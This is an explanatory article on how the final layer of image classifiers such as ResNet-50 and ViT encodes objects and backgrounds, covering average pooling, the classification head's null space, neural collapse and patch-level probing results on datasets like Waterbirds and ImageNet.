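# What the final layer of an image classifier encodes, and whether it separates objects from backgrounds

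## The final layer and four meanings of separation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "albatross", "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most of the network turns pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to patterns in the image. The last step, a single linear map, computes the class scores from the final features alone. Researchers study these features to learn which nameable properties they encode and whether they keep the object distinct from its surroundings. This distinction matters in practice because a classifier that recognises an albatross partly by the sea beneath it will do well on most photographs of albatrosses but may fail when the bird is in a meadow.

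### From photograph to class scores

The example input is a photograph of an albatross flying low over the sea, 224 pixels on each side, with three colour values per pixel. Two networks of different design serve as examples throughout.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. As the photograph passes through ResNet-50, the number of positions falls and the number of channels (filter responses at each position) rises, from 112 by 112 positions with 64 channels to 56 by 56 with 256, 28 by 28 with 512, 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048.

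That last array, the final grid, consists of 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers, one vector for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. Global average pooling takes the mean of these vectors to produce the image vector, which many papers call the penultimate-layer representation. The classification head is the linear map that follows. For each of 1,000 classes, it multiplies the 2,048 numbers by 2,048 learned weights, sums the products and adds a constant to give the class's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the albatross fills a square of 64 by 64 pixels aligned with the grid, it covers 4 of the 49 positions. The other 45 vectors, all centred on sea or sky, each have the same weight in the average as those 4.

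The vision transformer, or ViT, uses no convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an architecture from language processing to image patches. ViT-B/16 divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values, which a linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The network adds a code for the patch's position to this token. It also adds one more vector of the same length to the 196 patch tokens, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. All 197 tokens pass through twelve blocks. The final grid is then the 14 by 14 array of patch tokens, the image vector is the class token, and the head computes the logits from the class token alone.

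Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the labels act on the network only through the class token during training, so the network has to move information from the patches into that token. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that most of this transfer happens late. The study kept the class token out of the first eleven layers at test time and concluded that the last layer works much like learned pooling. The patch tokens that leave the twelfth block have no effect on the class scores, because the class token draws only on the tokens that entered that block. Studies of these final patch tokens therefore examine a by-product, though an informative one. Other transformers have no class token and average their patch tokens instead, much as ResNet-50 averages its final feature map.

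### Why one location carries information from another

Neither design guarantees that the vector over the bird describes the bird and the vector over the waves describes the waves.

In a convolutional network, the receptive field of a feature is the region of the input that can affect it. A filter uses the neighbours of a position as well as the position itself, so each layer widens the region, and it widens faster once the grid is coarse. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the receptive field at the end of ResNet-50 as 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph. Every pixel of the albatross can therefore affect even the vector in the corner farthest from the bird.

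Some pixels in a receptive field influence the feature much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a feature changes when a single pixel changes slightly. The influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve. In their idealised network of n layers, the full receptive field grows with n, but the region with real influence grows only with the square root of n. In a ResNet for street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the region with real influence was about 100 pixels across before training and close to 150 after it. This suggests that a ResNet vector over the waves depends a good deal on the bird if the bird is near, and rather little if it is at the other side of the picture.

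A transformer has no such fall-off built in. In self-attention, linear maps compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and d the length of one query, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each block of ViT-B/16 does this in twelve parallel attention heads, which are unrelated to the classification head, with d = 64. If the weights for a patch of sea total 0.7 on the patches that show the bird, then 70 per cent of that weighted sum comes from the bird patches, however far away they are.

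In practice, the amount of mixing depends on the model. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that every attention head in the highest layers of their transformers drew on the whole image. Yet the final patch tokens, except near the edges, still resembled their own patch of the input more than any other. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help carry the original patch forward. When they trained a transformer with average pooling instead of a class token, the link between token and place was much weaker. It was also weak in ResNets, which seems slightly at odds with the bell curve, but the two measurements differ. A feature may depend mostly on nearby pixels and still be too abstract to resemble the patch it came from.

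### Concept, foreground, background and scene

In this field, a concept is a property that people can name and that a researcher has matched to something in the representation. The property may be an object, a part such as a beak, a texture such as feathers, or a scene. It may be matched to a unit (such as one of the 2,048 channels), a direction in feature space (a weighted combination of channels), or a region of that space. The match is nearly always a matter of degree.

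The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is every other pixel. The scene is the kind of place the photograph shows, such as a forest, a street or open sea. The background usually reveals the scene, but a plain blue sky behind a bird shows hardly any scene at all.

Research on perception uses a related pair of terms, figure and ground, that do not depend on a label. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the division of a view into a salient figure and a receding ground. In a photograph of a dog beside its owner, both are figures, but if the label is "dog", the owner belongs to the background, together with the lawn and the fence. Such cases are common in real data. For example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*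 that most ImageNet photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, show it in a fisherman's hands.

The distinction between object and background is unclear in other cases too. A garden spider's web is background when the label is "garden spider", but "spider web" is also an ImageNet class. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) describes a photograph in which ResNet-50 assigns the web to "spider web" and the animal to "garden spider". This is sensible, but half of it would be wrong under a strict division into object and background. ImageNet also has classes such as "seashore" and "valley", for which the scene is the object and little is left as background. If the water reflects the albatross, the reflection is shaped like a bird but consists of background pixels.

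Annotation also makes the boundary between object and background less precise. Many studies take the foreground from a bounding box, and a box around an albatross with spread wings contains a lot of sea. Karjauv counts a grid position as foreground if even one of its pixels is, so a 32-pixel square of water can be labeled foreground because it includes the tip of a wing. The distinction can still be useful, but small differences between studies may come from how each defined the foreground.

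### Four meanings of separation

Spatial separation means that some rule can tell the vectors at object locations in the final grid from those at background locations. Suppose that one channel has values between 4 and 6 at the four positions over the albatross and below 1 at the other 45. A threshold of 2 then separates the bird from the background. If attention has instead spread the bird's features so evenly that all 196 patch tokens are nearly identical, no rule will locate the bird, although the classifier may still name it correctly. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests for spatial separation by using linear classifiers to sort single patches into figure and ground.

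Decodability concerns the image vector, which no longer has separate locations. It holds if one linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the frozen features) can recover the object and another can recover the background. For example, suppose every species in a set of photographs appears equally often over sea and over meadow. Object and background are decodable if one probe can identify the species and another can distinguish sea from meadow, both from the same 2,048 numbers. But a network trained to distinguish birds from lorries, with both equally common in every setting, might discard the setting altogether. The probe for sea and meadow would then do no better than chance, so decodability would fail, which would be desirable for many purposes.

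Geometric separation is stricter, requiring object and background information to lie in different directions, ideally at right angles. For example, a two-dimensional image vector could equal a·u + b·v, where a is the amount of albatross in the photograph, b is the amount of water, and u and v are the directions in which the network encodes them. If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the separation is perfect, because adding water does not change the albatross coordinate. If v is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the separation fails, because the cosine between the directions is 0.8 and adding water moves the vector a long way towards "albatross". Both amounts can still be decoded, because decoding requires only that u and v do not lie on one line. The vector is (a + 0.8b, 0.6b), so dividing the second coordinate by 0.6 gives b, and subtracting 0.8b from the first gives a.

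Functional separation concerns how the classifier uses its features. It holds if the class scores depend on the object and do not change when the background changes. In the example with directions at right angles, if the head's weights for "albatross" are (1, 0), the logit is a, and replacing the sea with a meadow makes no difference. If the weights are (1, 0.5), the logit is a + 0.5b, and the sea adds to the score. The features are the same in both cases and only the head differs. Functional separation does not require right angles. With the oblique directions, the weights (1, −4/3) cancel the water's contribution exactly and give a logit of a. A background change that raised all 1,000 logits by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so functional separation should be judged by the differences between logits.

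Studies that seem to disagree have often tested different meanings of separation. Kirichenko and colleagues report that networks whose predictions depend heavily on the background can still contain good features for the object, which is decodability without functional separation. A paper that swaps backgrounds and counts changed predictions may describe the same network as background-dependent, and the two findings would be compatible and correct. Neither result determines the angle between the object and background directions.

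### The datasets that recur

ImageNet-1K is the standard training set for image classifiers. It has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation, each with one of 1,000 labels. COCO contains everyday scenes with objects from 80 categories, each object outlined. Around 60 per cent of the COCO images that Karjauv kept show more than one category, which makes the collection useful for questions about location.

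Three further datasets consist of edited or assembled images. One of these, ImageNet-9, comes from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and includes versions of the images with the object removed, placed on black, or placed on a background from another photograph. In one version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, to control for the traces that cutting and pasting leave.

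The Waterbirds dataset combines bird photographs with land or water backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds are on the matching background. The two matching combinations have 3,498 and 1,057 images, while the two mismatched ones have only 184 and 56. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the class in training but is not part of the bird. UrbanCars shows city and country types of car, and it has two spurious features, since both the background and an extra object beside the car tend to match the type.

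### The answer in brief

The final layer of a trained image classifier encodes both the object and its background, and separates them only partly. Simple tests can usually locate the object in the final grid and recover both object and background from the image vector. The class scores still change with the background, often because of how the head weights features that are themselves adequate. The least settled of the four questions is whether object and background occupy directions at right angles.

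## What pooling, the classification head and training imply in theory

Part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of the last layers, without measuring a trained network. Average pooling determines how object and background features combine, and the shape of the classification head restricts how much of the result can affect the class scores. Long training has a known limit in which background information disappears.

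### Average pooling weights object and background by area

Let h₁ to h_N be the vectors of the final grid, and let W and b be the head's weights and constants. Global average pooling gives the image vector h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_N)/N, and the head gives the logits z = Wh̄ + b. Because W is linear, the multiplication can come before the averaging:

z = (1/N) · Σᵢ (Whᵢ + b)

The image's logits are therefore exactly the mean of the logits that the head would give at each location. Karjauv compares this to multiple-instance learning, in which a bag of items has a label but the individual items do not. Here the bag is the image and the items are the grid locations.

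If the object covers a share a of the locations, the image vector is a·f + (1 − a)·g, where f is the mean feature vector over the object and g is the mean over the background. Suppose an albatross fills 10 of the 49 locations in ResNet-50. At those 10, the logit for "albatross" is 12 and the logit for a rival class, "seashore", is 3. At the other 39, the two logits are 2 and 5. The image's logits are then (10 × 12 + 39 × 2)/49 = 4.04 for "albatross" and (10 × 3 + 39 × 5)/49 = 4.59 for "seashore". The classifier outputs "seashore", even though "albatross" has the higher logit at every location the bird covers.

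"Albatross" leads by 9 on the bird and trails by 3 elsewhere, so if the bird fills a fraction a of the grid, "albatross" wins only when 9a is greater than 3(1 − a). The bird must therefore fill more than a quarter of the grid, or at least 13 locations. A misleading background should thus affect small objects most, even when spatial separation is perfect. If background locations gave every class the same logit, they would shrink the lead to 9a but could not reverse it. However, standard classifiers have no class for "nothing here", and Karjauv notes that this forces even empty regions into the list of object classes.

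Object and background can both remain decodable after averaging. Suppose that one channel has the value 5 at the 10 locations over the bird and 0 elsewhere, while another has 5 at the 39 locations over the water and 0 over the bird. After pooling, the bird channel is 10 × 5/49 = 1.02 and the water channel is 39 × 5/49 = 3.98. Both signals remain, partly because the final values in ResNet-50 are never negative, so two locations cannot cancel each other within a channel. The background makes up more of the image vector than the bird does. Pooling loses the layout, so 20 locations with the value 2.5 would give the same 1.02 as the 10 bird locations.

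During training, every location also receives the same gradient. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the vector at one location is Wᵀ(p − y)/N, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. The label "albatross" therefore pushes the vectors over the sea in the same direction as the vectors over the bird. If the sea appears in most albatross photographs, the network can lower its loss by making sea features resemble albatross features. If the sea appears equally often with every class, these pushes largely cancel over the training set.

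The identity is exact, but each location's logits can depend on more than that patch of the photograph, because receptive fields overlap and self-attention mixes tokens. As a result, f contains some background information and g some object information, so replacing the sea with a meadow can change the image logits through both terms. The identity also requires every step from the average to the logits to be linear. A nonlinear hidden layer or a normalisation step between pooling and head breaks it.

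In a transformer that classifies from a class token, the image's logits are not the average of the patches' logits. In the last block, the class token receives an attention-weighted sum. The weights differ between images and between attention heads, whereas in average pooling they are always 1/N. If 8 of 196 patches show the bird, they cover 4 per cent of the image but could receive 60 per cent of the weight. The block then adds this sum to what the class token gathered in earlier blocks and passes the result through further nonlinear layers. Karjauv applied the head of a class-token ViT-B/16 to its final patch tokens and often got sensible classes, even though those tokens play no part in the class scores. In theory, then, average pooling dilutes an object's contribution according to its area, while the weighting in a class-token model depends on training.

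### Directions that the head cannot read

The image vector may contain background information that does not affect the class scores. In ResNet-50, the head's weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Its rank is at most 1,000, so its null space, the set of vectors ν for which Wν = 0, has at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. Adding any such ν to an image vector f leaves all logits unchanged, since W(f + ν) = Wf + Wν = Wf. If only the differences between logits must stay the same, ν can come from a space of at least 1,049 dimensions.

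If a change of background moves the image vector by Δ, the logits stay the same exactly when Δ lies in the null space. This is what functional separation means at the last layer. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the weights (1, −4/3) cancelled the water's contribution, so the water direction lay in the null space even though it was far from perpendicular to the albatross direction.

The size of the null space depends on the width of the image vector relative to the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the head of EfficientNet-B0 leaves at least 280 of 1,280 dimensions unused, and that of the transformer Swin-B leaves at least 24 of 1,024. ViT-B/16 has only 768 dimensions, so its head may use all of them. Some directions could still have very small weights, and background stored there would do little harm. A ResNet-50 with a two-class head for Waterbirds has at least 2,046 unused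 dimensions, which leaves much scope for retraining the head alone.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector, Wᵀ(p − y), is a weighted sum of the rows of W. Every row is perpendicular to the null space of W, so the loss does not directly push background information into that space. Training can change the null-space part of a feature vector only indirectly, through filters that also shape the part that affects the head's output.

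To find out what the null space contains, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, split the feature vectors of trained classifiers into a part that affects the logits and a part that does not. They used the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. The columns with no effect form a matrix Vₙ and span the null space. The null part of a feature vector f is VₙVₙᵀf, and subtracting it from f gives a vector with the same logits.

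To describe the content of both vectors in words, the researchers fitted a linear map from each classifier's image vectors to those of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures rather than class labels, which places matching images and texts close together. They then computed two scores. The image score is the angle between the mapped vectors with and without the null part, so it measures any change in content. The attribute score is the change in the angle to a text, such as "an image of a jellyfish", when the null part is removed. The researchers consider a classifier good if it has a high image score and a low attribute score for the true class, which means its null space contains plenty of variation but little of it is about the class. The supplement to *Make it SING* describes image scores below about 10 degrees and attribute scores below about 3 degrees as barely perceptible.

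Yadid and colleagues compared five classifiers on 10,000 feature vectors each, drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DinoViT, a transformer pretrained without labels by the DINO method and then fine-tuned, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score. ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network pretrained with weak supervision, had the lowest. In DinoViT, removing the null part typically changed the angle to the true class by less than 1 degree. In ResNet-50, the share of content in the null space varied by class and was much higher for classes such as porcupine and sports car.

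A further test moved the features of sports cars towards "jellyfish" using only changes within the null space. Each step was large enough to give an image score of 40 degrees, but the logits stayed the same.

| Classifier | Unread dimensions guaranteed by its width | Change in angle to "jellyfish" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,048 | 12.0° |
| EfficientNet | 792 for version B4, 280 for B0 | 12.4° |
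| BiT-ResNet | 1,048 | 9.2° |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1,048 | 11.2° |
| DinoViT | 24 | 5.0° |

(The main text names EfficientNet-B4, while the supplement lists B0.)

The middle column makes the comparison between architectures hard to interpret. Yadid and colleagues attribute DinoViT's result to its large and varied pretraining data, but its class token has 1,024 dimensions, so its null space may have only 24. A random direction keeps about 72 per cent of its length when projected onto 1,048 of 2,048 dimensions, but only about 15 per cent when projected onto 24 of 1,024. DinoViT therefore has fewer dimensions in which class information could lie without affecting the classifier's output. A fair test would compare models of equal width.

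The direct evidence on backgrounds comes from one case. Yadid and colleagues compared DinoViT's features for the Arabian camel with 30 concepts, and the closest was "desert". Removing the null part of the features hardly changed the angles, which places the desert in the part that affects the logits, where it could act as a spurious feature. DinoViT's small null space cannot fully explain this, because the same procedure shifted its jellyfish features considerably more. The result does not establish that the desert raises the camel's logit rather than that of some other desert class. It also fits poorly with the paper's claim that some spurious attributes are irrelevant to DinoViT's head, since the angles to such attributes should change a lot when the null part is removed.

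The translation is imprecise. On 2,000 validation images, the linear map's output had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true CLIP vectors, an angle of roughly 27 degrees, while many of the reported effects are below 12 degrees. Much of that error may cancel when the same map translates both vectors of a pair. But the researchers fitted the map to the features of real photographs, and a vector without its null part may not resemble any of them. The algebra guarantees that ResNet-50 can hold background information without using it. How much of the background ends up in the null part remains unmeasured, because the image score does not distinguish a new background from a new pose or colour.

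### Neural collapse would erase the background

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four trends, which they called neural collapse:

- The image vectors of each class shrink towards their mean (NC1).
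- The class means, measured from the mean of all classes, approach equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles (NC2). With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), which for 1,000 classes is about −0.001, or almost a right angle.
- The head's weight vectors line up with these class means (NC3).
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest (NC4).

NC1 alone implies that, under full collapse, a probe can recover the background of a training image only as far as the class predicts it. Every training photograph of an albatross then has the same image vector, μ, so the probe must give the same answer for an albatross over the sea and an albatross over a meadow. It does best by naming the class's most common background. In the Waterbirds training set, such a probe would be right for 95 per cent of the 4,795 images and wrong for all 240 birds on a mismatched background.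 If each class appeared equally often on land and water, it would do no better than chance.

On the training images, functional separation would be complete, because no background information would remain to change the scores. The angle between object and background directions would be undefined, because there would be no background direction within a class. This would not imply that the network identifies the class from the object. It could map most albatross photographs to μ using the sea and the rest using memorised details, and it might then map a new photograph of an albatross in a meadow somewhere else.

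With average pooling, full collapse also constrains the final grid, because a bird that fills 4 locations and one that fills 40 must give the same average. This can happen if every location carries the same class vector, in which case the grid no longer separates bird from background, or if the features over a smaller bird are correspondingly stronger. If the grid still distinguishes bird from sea, and the features have similar strength whatever the bird's size, the network cannot have collapsed fully.

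Near-collapse restricts a probe much less than complete collapse does. Suppose that albatrosses over the sea have the vector μ + εw and those over a meadow have μ − εw, where w is perpendicular to all differences between class means. A probe along w with its threshold at the value for μ separates the two groups perfectly, however small ε is, provided that other variation along w is smaller still. The background's effect on the logits, however, shrinks in proportion to ε. Near-collapse therefore limits how much the background can change the logits of training images, but a probe may still be able to decode the background.

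Large classifiers do not get close to full collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured NC1 as tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † marks the pseudoinverse. NC1 is zero at full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that NC1 in their curves falls to about 0.0001 on MNIST's handwritten digits but stays above 1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet runs used only 600 images per class and no data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, which should have made collapse easier than in ordinary training.

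The 2026 paper also divides the typical distance between an image vector and its class mean by the length of that mean. The ratio is about 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and about 0.33 on ImageNet, the latter taken from earlier work by Cui and colleagues. Even 0.33 probably understates the spread, because the length of the class mean includes a component shared by all classes, which does not help tell them apart. The paper attributes the gap to task difficulty, augmentation and stopping training early.

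Factors other than the number of classes can also limit collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, expected collapse to explain why retraining the head helps on datasets with spurious features. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, which has two classes, for more than three times the usual number of steps. NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, within a factor of ten of its value on held-out images. However, their vectors had 100,352 dimensions, the size of the whole 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Two photographs with the same bird in different corners can have the same average over the grid but different full vectors, so the pooled image vectors may have collapsed further than this measurement suggests.

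For transformers, training results also differ from the theory. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that collapse is the best solution in the limit of infinitely many blocks, given suitable regularisation, and reports more collapse in deeper networks. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches this solution. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), the NC1 of a small vision transformer trained on MNIST levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not fall below 0.01 in 800 epochs.

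A low NC1 can mislead, because this standard measure can approach zero while the points of a class keep some structure. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained fully connected networks on four small image datasets and found that NC1 in the last hidden layer fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while a topological measure of variability within classes rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. The experiments do not show that the remaining structure concerns backgrounds, and MNIST images have hardly any background.

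These results mainly concern the images a network was trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, and that stronger collapse in training sometimes went with worse results on new data and tasks. A probe therefore has a good chance of detecting the background in new photographs, even when the network's features for its training images have nearly collapsed.

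## Reading the final grid patch by patch

Spatial separation is the easiest of the four meanings to test, because datasets with outlined or boxed objects give the correct answer for every location. Researchers either train a new linear classifier on the patch features or apply the model's own classification head to them. The head detects only differences that affect the class scores, while a new classifier can detect any difference between the vectors over, for example, an albatross and those over the sea.

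### Linear probes for figure and ground

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* is the widest test with new classifiers, covering 25 pretrained transformers. Six of them are object-recognition models trained on ImageNet labels: base and large versions of AugReg (the original ViT with a better training recipe), DeiT III and FlexiViT. The rest include CLIP, the DINO models and masked image models, which learn by filling in hidden patches. The photographs came from MSRA-10K, where each image has one dominant object and a mask of its outline.

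The researchers froze each network and fitted a logistic regression at every layer. For a patch with feature vector h, this probe computes σ(wᵀh + b), the probability that the patch belongs to an object. It must separate objects from backgrounds in all images with one direction w and one threshold. The researchers left out patches that contain both object and background, which makes the task somewhat easier than segmenting a whole photograph.

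At each model's best layer, the probe correctly classified between 95.8 and 98.2 per cent of the patches in new photographs. The large DeiT III had the highest score and the base FlexiViT the lowest, so label-trained models are at both ends of the range. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and patch tokens encode their position, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. A baseline that used only position reached 79.8 per cent. Probes did much worse on networks with random weights than on trained ones, so the separation comes from training and not from the architecture.

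The strongest baseline was given the true outlines and chose the figure by area alone. It scored 92.4 per cent, so a network that can divide an image into regions needs little else to score in the nineties. This makes the probes' results less striking, though dividing an image into regions is already a large part of spatial separation.

To find out which cues the probes relied on, the researchers kept the outlines and filled figure and ground with random textures or flat colours. They then applied the same probes without retraining. The large BEiT-3, a masked image model, scored 98.1 per cent on photographs and 98.6 on the altered images. Scores fell for most label-trained models, from 97.1 to 90.9 per cent for the large AugReg and from 95.8 to 85.8 for the base FlexiViT. DeiT III was less affected, with the large version scoring 94.6 per cent on the altered images. The area rule scored 94.4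 per cent on these images.

The comparison is only weak evidence that training on labels makes the separation depend on texture, because the BEiT and BEiT-3 checkpoints, which the study counts as masked image models, had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. The large BEiT-3 was the most robust model of all, so the training recipe may matter more than the labels. Probes trained directly on the altered images scored at least 96.4 per cent for every model, so figure and ground remain linearly separable in AugReg and FlexiViT after a change of texture, but along a somewhat different direction.

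Further tests used artificial images without recognisable objects. In one set, a random shape lay entirely within a background, with sizes and positions that made simple rules unreliable. Position alone scored 72.1 per cent and area alone 66.0. The probes trained on photographs reached 98.6 per cent on the large BEiT-3, about 94 on DeiT III, 87 on AugReg and between 79 and 83 on FlexiViT. In another set, a curved edge divided the image in two and the convex side counted as the figure. The best result was 73.0 per cent, and the label-trained models scored between 55.5 and 62.6, compared with 51 to 55 for simple baselines. The probes showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions. The direction w therefore seems to distinguish an enclosed thing from its surroundings, whether or not the thing belongs to any class.

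Each of these percentages comes from the model's best layer, not from the final grid. Figure-ground information rises over the first few layers, peaks around the middle of the network, and in some models drops again towards the end. For the large BEiT-3, the illustrated predictions come from layer 12 of 24. The curves for ordinary photographs are rather flat, so the final grid probably still separates figure from ground well in most of these models, but less well than the best layer.

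One plausible reason for the decline is that the training loss does not constrain the final patch tokens of a class-token model, since they do not affect the class scores. In linear-probe experiments on image classification, *Layer by layer, module by module* identifies a mismatch between pretraining and test images as the main cause of poorer results in deeper layers. Such a mismatch might also explain a drop on artificial shapes, but it is a less convincing explanation for MSRA-10K, which consists of ordinary photographs of single objects.

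### Applying the classification head at every location

Karjauv calls the second approach a dense readout. It applies the trained head to each vector of the final grid, which gives a set of local logits at each location. The top class at a location is the one with the highest local logit. In models with average pooling, the image's logits are exactly the average of the local logits.

The main experiment used five ImageNet classifiers with average pooling and a 7 by 7 grid. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines convolution with attention. Karjauv ran each on the ImageNet validation images in three versions: unchanged, with everything outside the object's bounding boxes hidden, and with everything inside them hidden. The table also includes a ViT-B/16 with a class token.

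| Model | Images with the true class on top at one or more object locations | Object locations with the true class on top | Images with the true class on top at one or more background locations | The same, with the object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 93.7% | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.7% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin-B | 94.2% | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
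| MaxViT-B | 94.8% | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.8% | 72.7% | 86.2% | 24.4% |

In all five pooled models, the true class ranks first at one or more locations on the object in about 94 per cent of images. The models differ much more in the background. In Swin and MaxViT, the true class ranks first at a background location in about nine images out of ten, but in more than half of all images it no longer does so once the object is hidden. Much of the background evidence must therefore have come from the object. In ResNet-50, the background rate is low even with the object visible, and hiding the object lowers it by only 6 points. The drop in EfficientNet is between these, at 31 points, so convolutional and attention-based models do not divide sharply.

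Hiding the background barely changed how often the true class ranked first at object locations. The share went from 33.7 to 33.5 per cent in ResNet-50 and from 75.2 to 76.0 per cent in Swin. The top class read from the vectors over the object therefore depends mostly on what is inside the box.

The figure of 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because an image counts as correct if just one location on the object gives the true class. The same models succeed about as often, on 94.3 to 96.9 per cent of images, when they are allowed five guesses for the whole image (top-5 accuracy). The share of object locations that give the true class is a stricter measure, and for ResNet-50 it is only a third.

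Bounding boxes lower that share because every grid square that a box touches counts as an object location. A box of 100 by 100 pixels has the area of about 10 squares but touches between 16 and 25, many of which show mostly sea or grass. The boxes are the same for both models, so they cannot explain why ResNet-50 scores 34 per cent and MaxViT 77. A better explanation is that MaxViT's attention spreads the object's class over the whole neighbourhood, including the corners of the box, so its higher score is not evidence that it locates objects more precisely.

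The background measure is also lenient. It counts an image if the true class ranks first at even one background location, and an image with a small object has more than 40 background locations. The 89 per cent for Swin therefore does not mean that the head predicts the true class across most of the background. Karjauv also tried discarding locations with weak evidence, but this helped little. In one setting for Swin, the background rate fell only from 89.2 to 85.7 per cent, while the share of correct object locations fell from 75.2 to 70.7 per cent.

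The 25 to 38 per cent that remains after the object is hidden looks like evidence from the context. This is convincing for some classes. In Swin, "basketball" is still the top class somewhere in the background of 96 per cent of its images when the ball is hidden, probably because of the players and the court. But hiding an object also introduces a large artificial patch. In ResNet-50, hiding the object raises the rate from 33.3 to 71.8 per cent for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 32.7 to 55.1 per cent for the tench.

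Karjauv examined one such case, the photograph of the garden spider in its web. When a mask hid the spider, the predictions at several locations over the web changed from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then used a generative model to paint the spider out, and the web locations kept the correct class. Placing the same mask over the now empty centre of the web changed them to "garden spider" again, so the mask alone was enough to cause the change. This is only one image, but it is a reason to treat the last column of the table as a rough estimate of what context contributes.

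### Does averaging hide the right answer?

On ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, Karjauv found that models ranked the true class first at one or more locations far more often than they did for the whole image. ResNet-50 classified 7.2 per cent of the images correctly, but ranked the true class first at one or more locations in 38.9 per cent. The figures were 3.8 and 30.6 per cent for EfficientNet, and 23.3 and 56.9 per cent for MaxViT. Karjauv takes this to suggest that many of the errors arise from averaging across locations.

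Pooling should cause such errors for small objects, but the size of the effect is uncertain. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct answer at any of the 49 locations counts, even one on the background. Merely allowing five guesses for the whole image raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 7.2 to 24.8 per cent. With 49 chances, some answers will be correct by luck, so a useful control would be to measure how often a similar but absent class ranks first at any location. The explanation is also limited, because even in MaxViT the true class does not rank first at any location in 43 per cent of the images, and choosing a single location would not give the right answer for those.

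A second experiment tested whether labels for whole images can teach a network to localise. Karjauv generated images with three to five geometric symbols from 20 classes on a plain background, and labelled each image with only one of its symbols, chosen at random. A network that recognises every symbol can still only guess which one the label refers to, so its expected accuracy is the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or 26 per cent. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both trained from scratch, came close to this accuracy. At locations that touched a symbol, the ResNet's top class was one of the symbols present there 94 per cent of the time. The transformer reached 63 per cent and fell to 35.5 per cent with further training, although Karjauv warns that the transformer's training recipe was light.

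The plain backgrounds in this experiment carried no information about the class, whereas the sea in a photograph of an albatross does. The experiment shows that good localisation is possible with average pooling, and the ImageNet results show how well networks localise after ordinary training.

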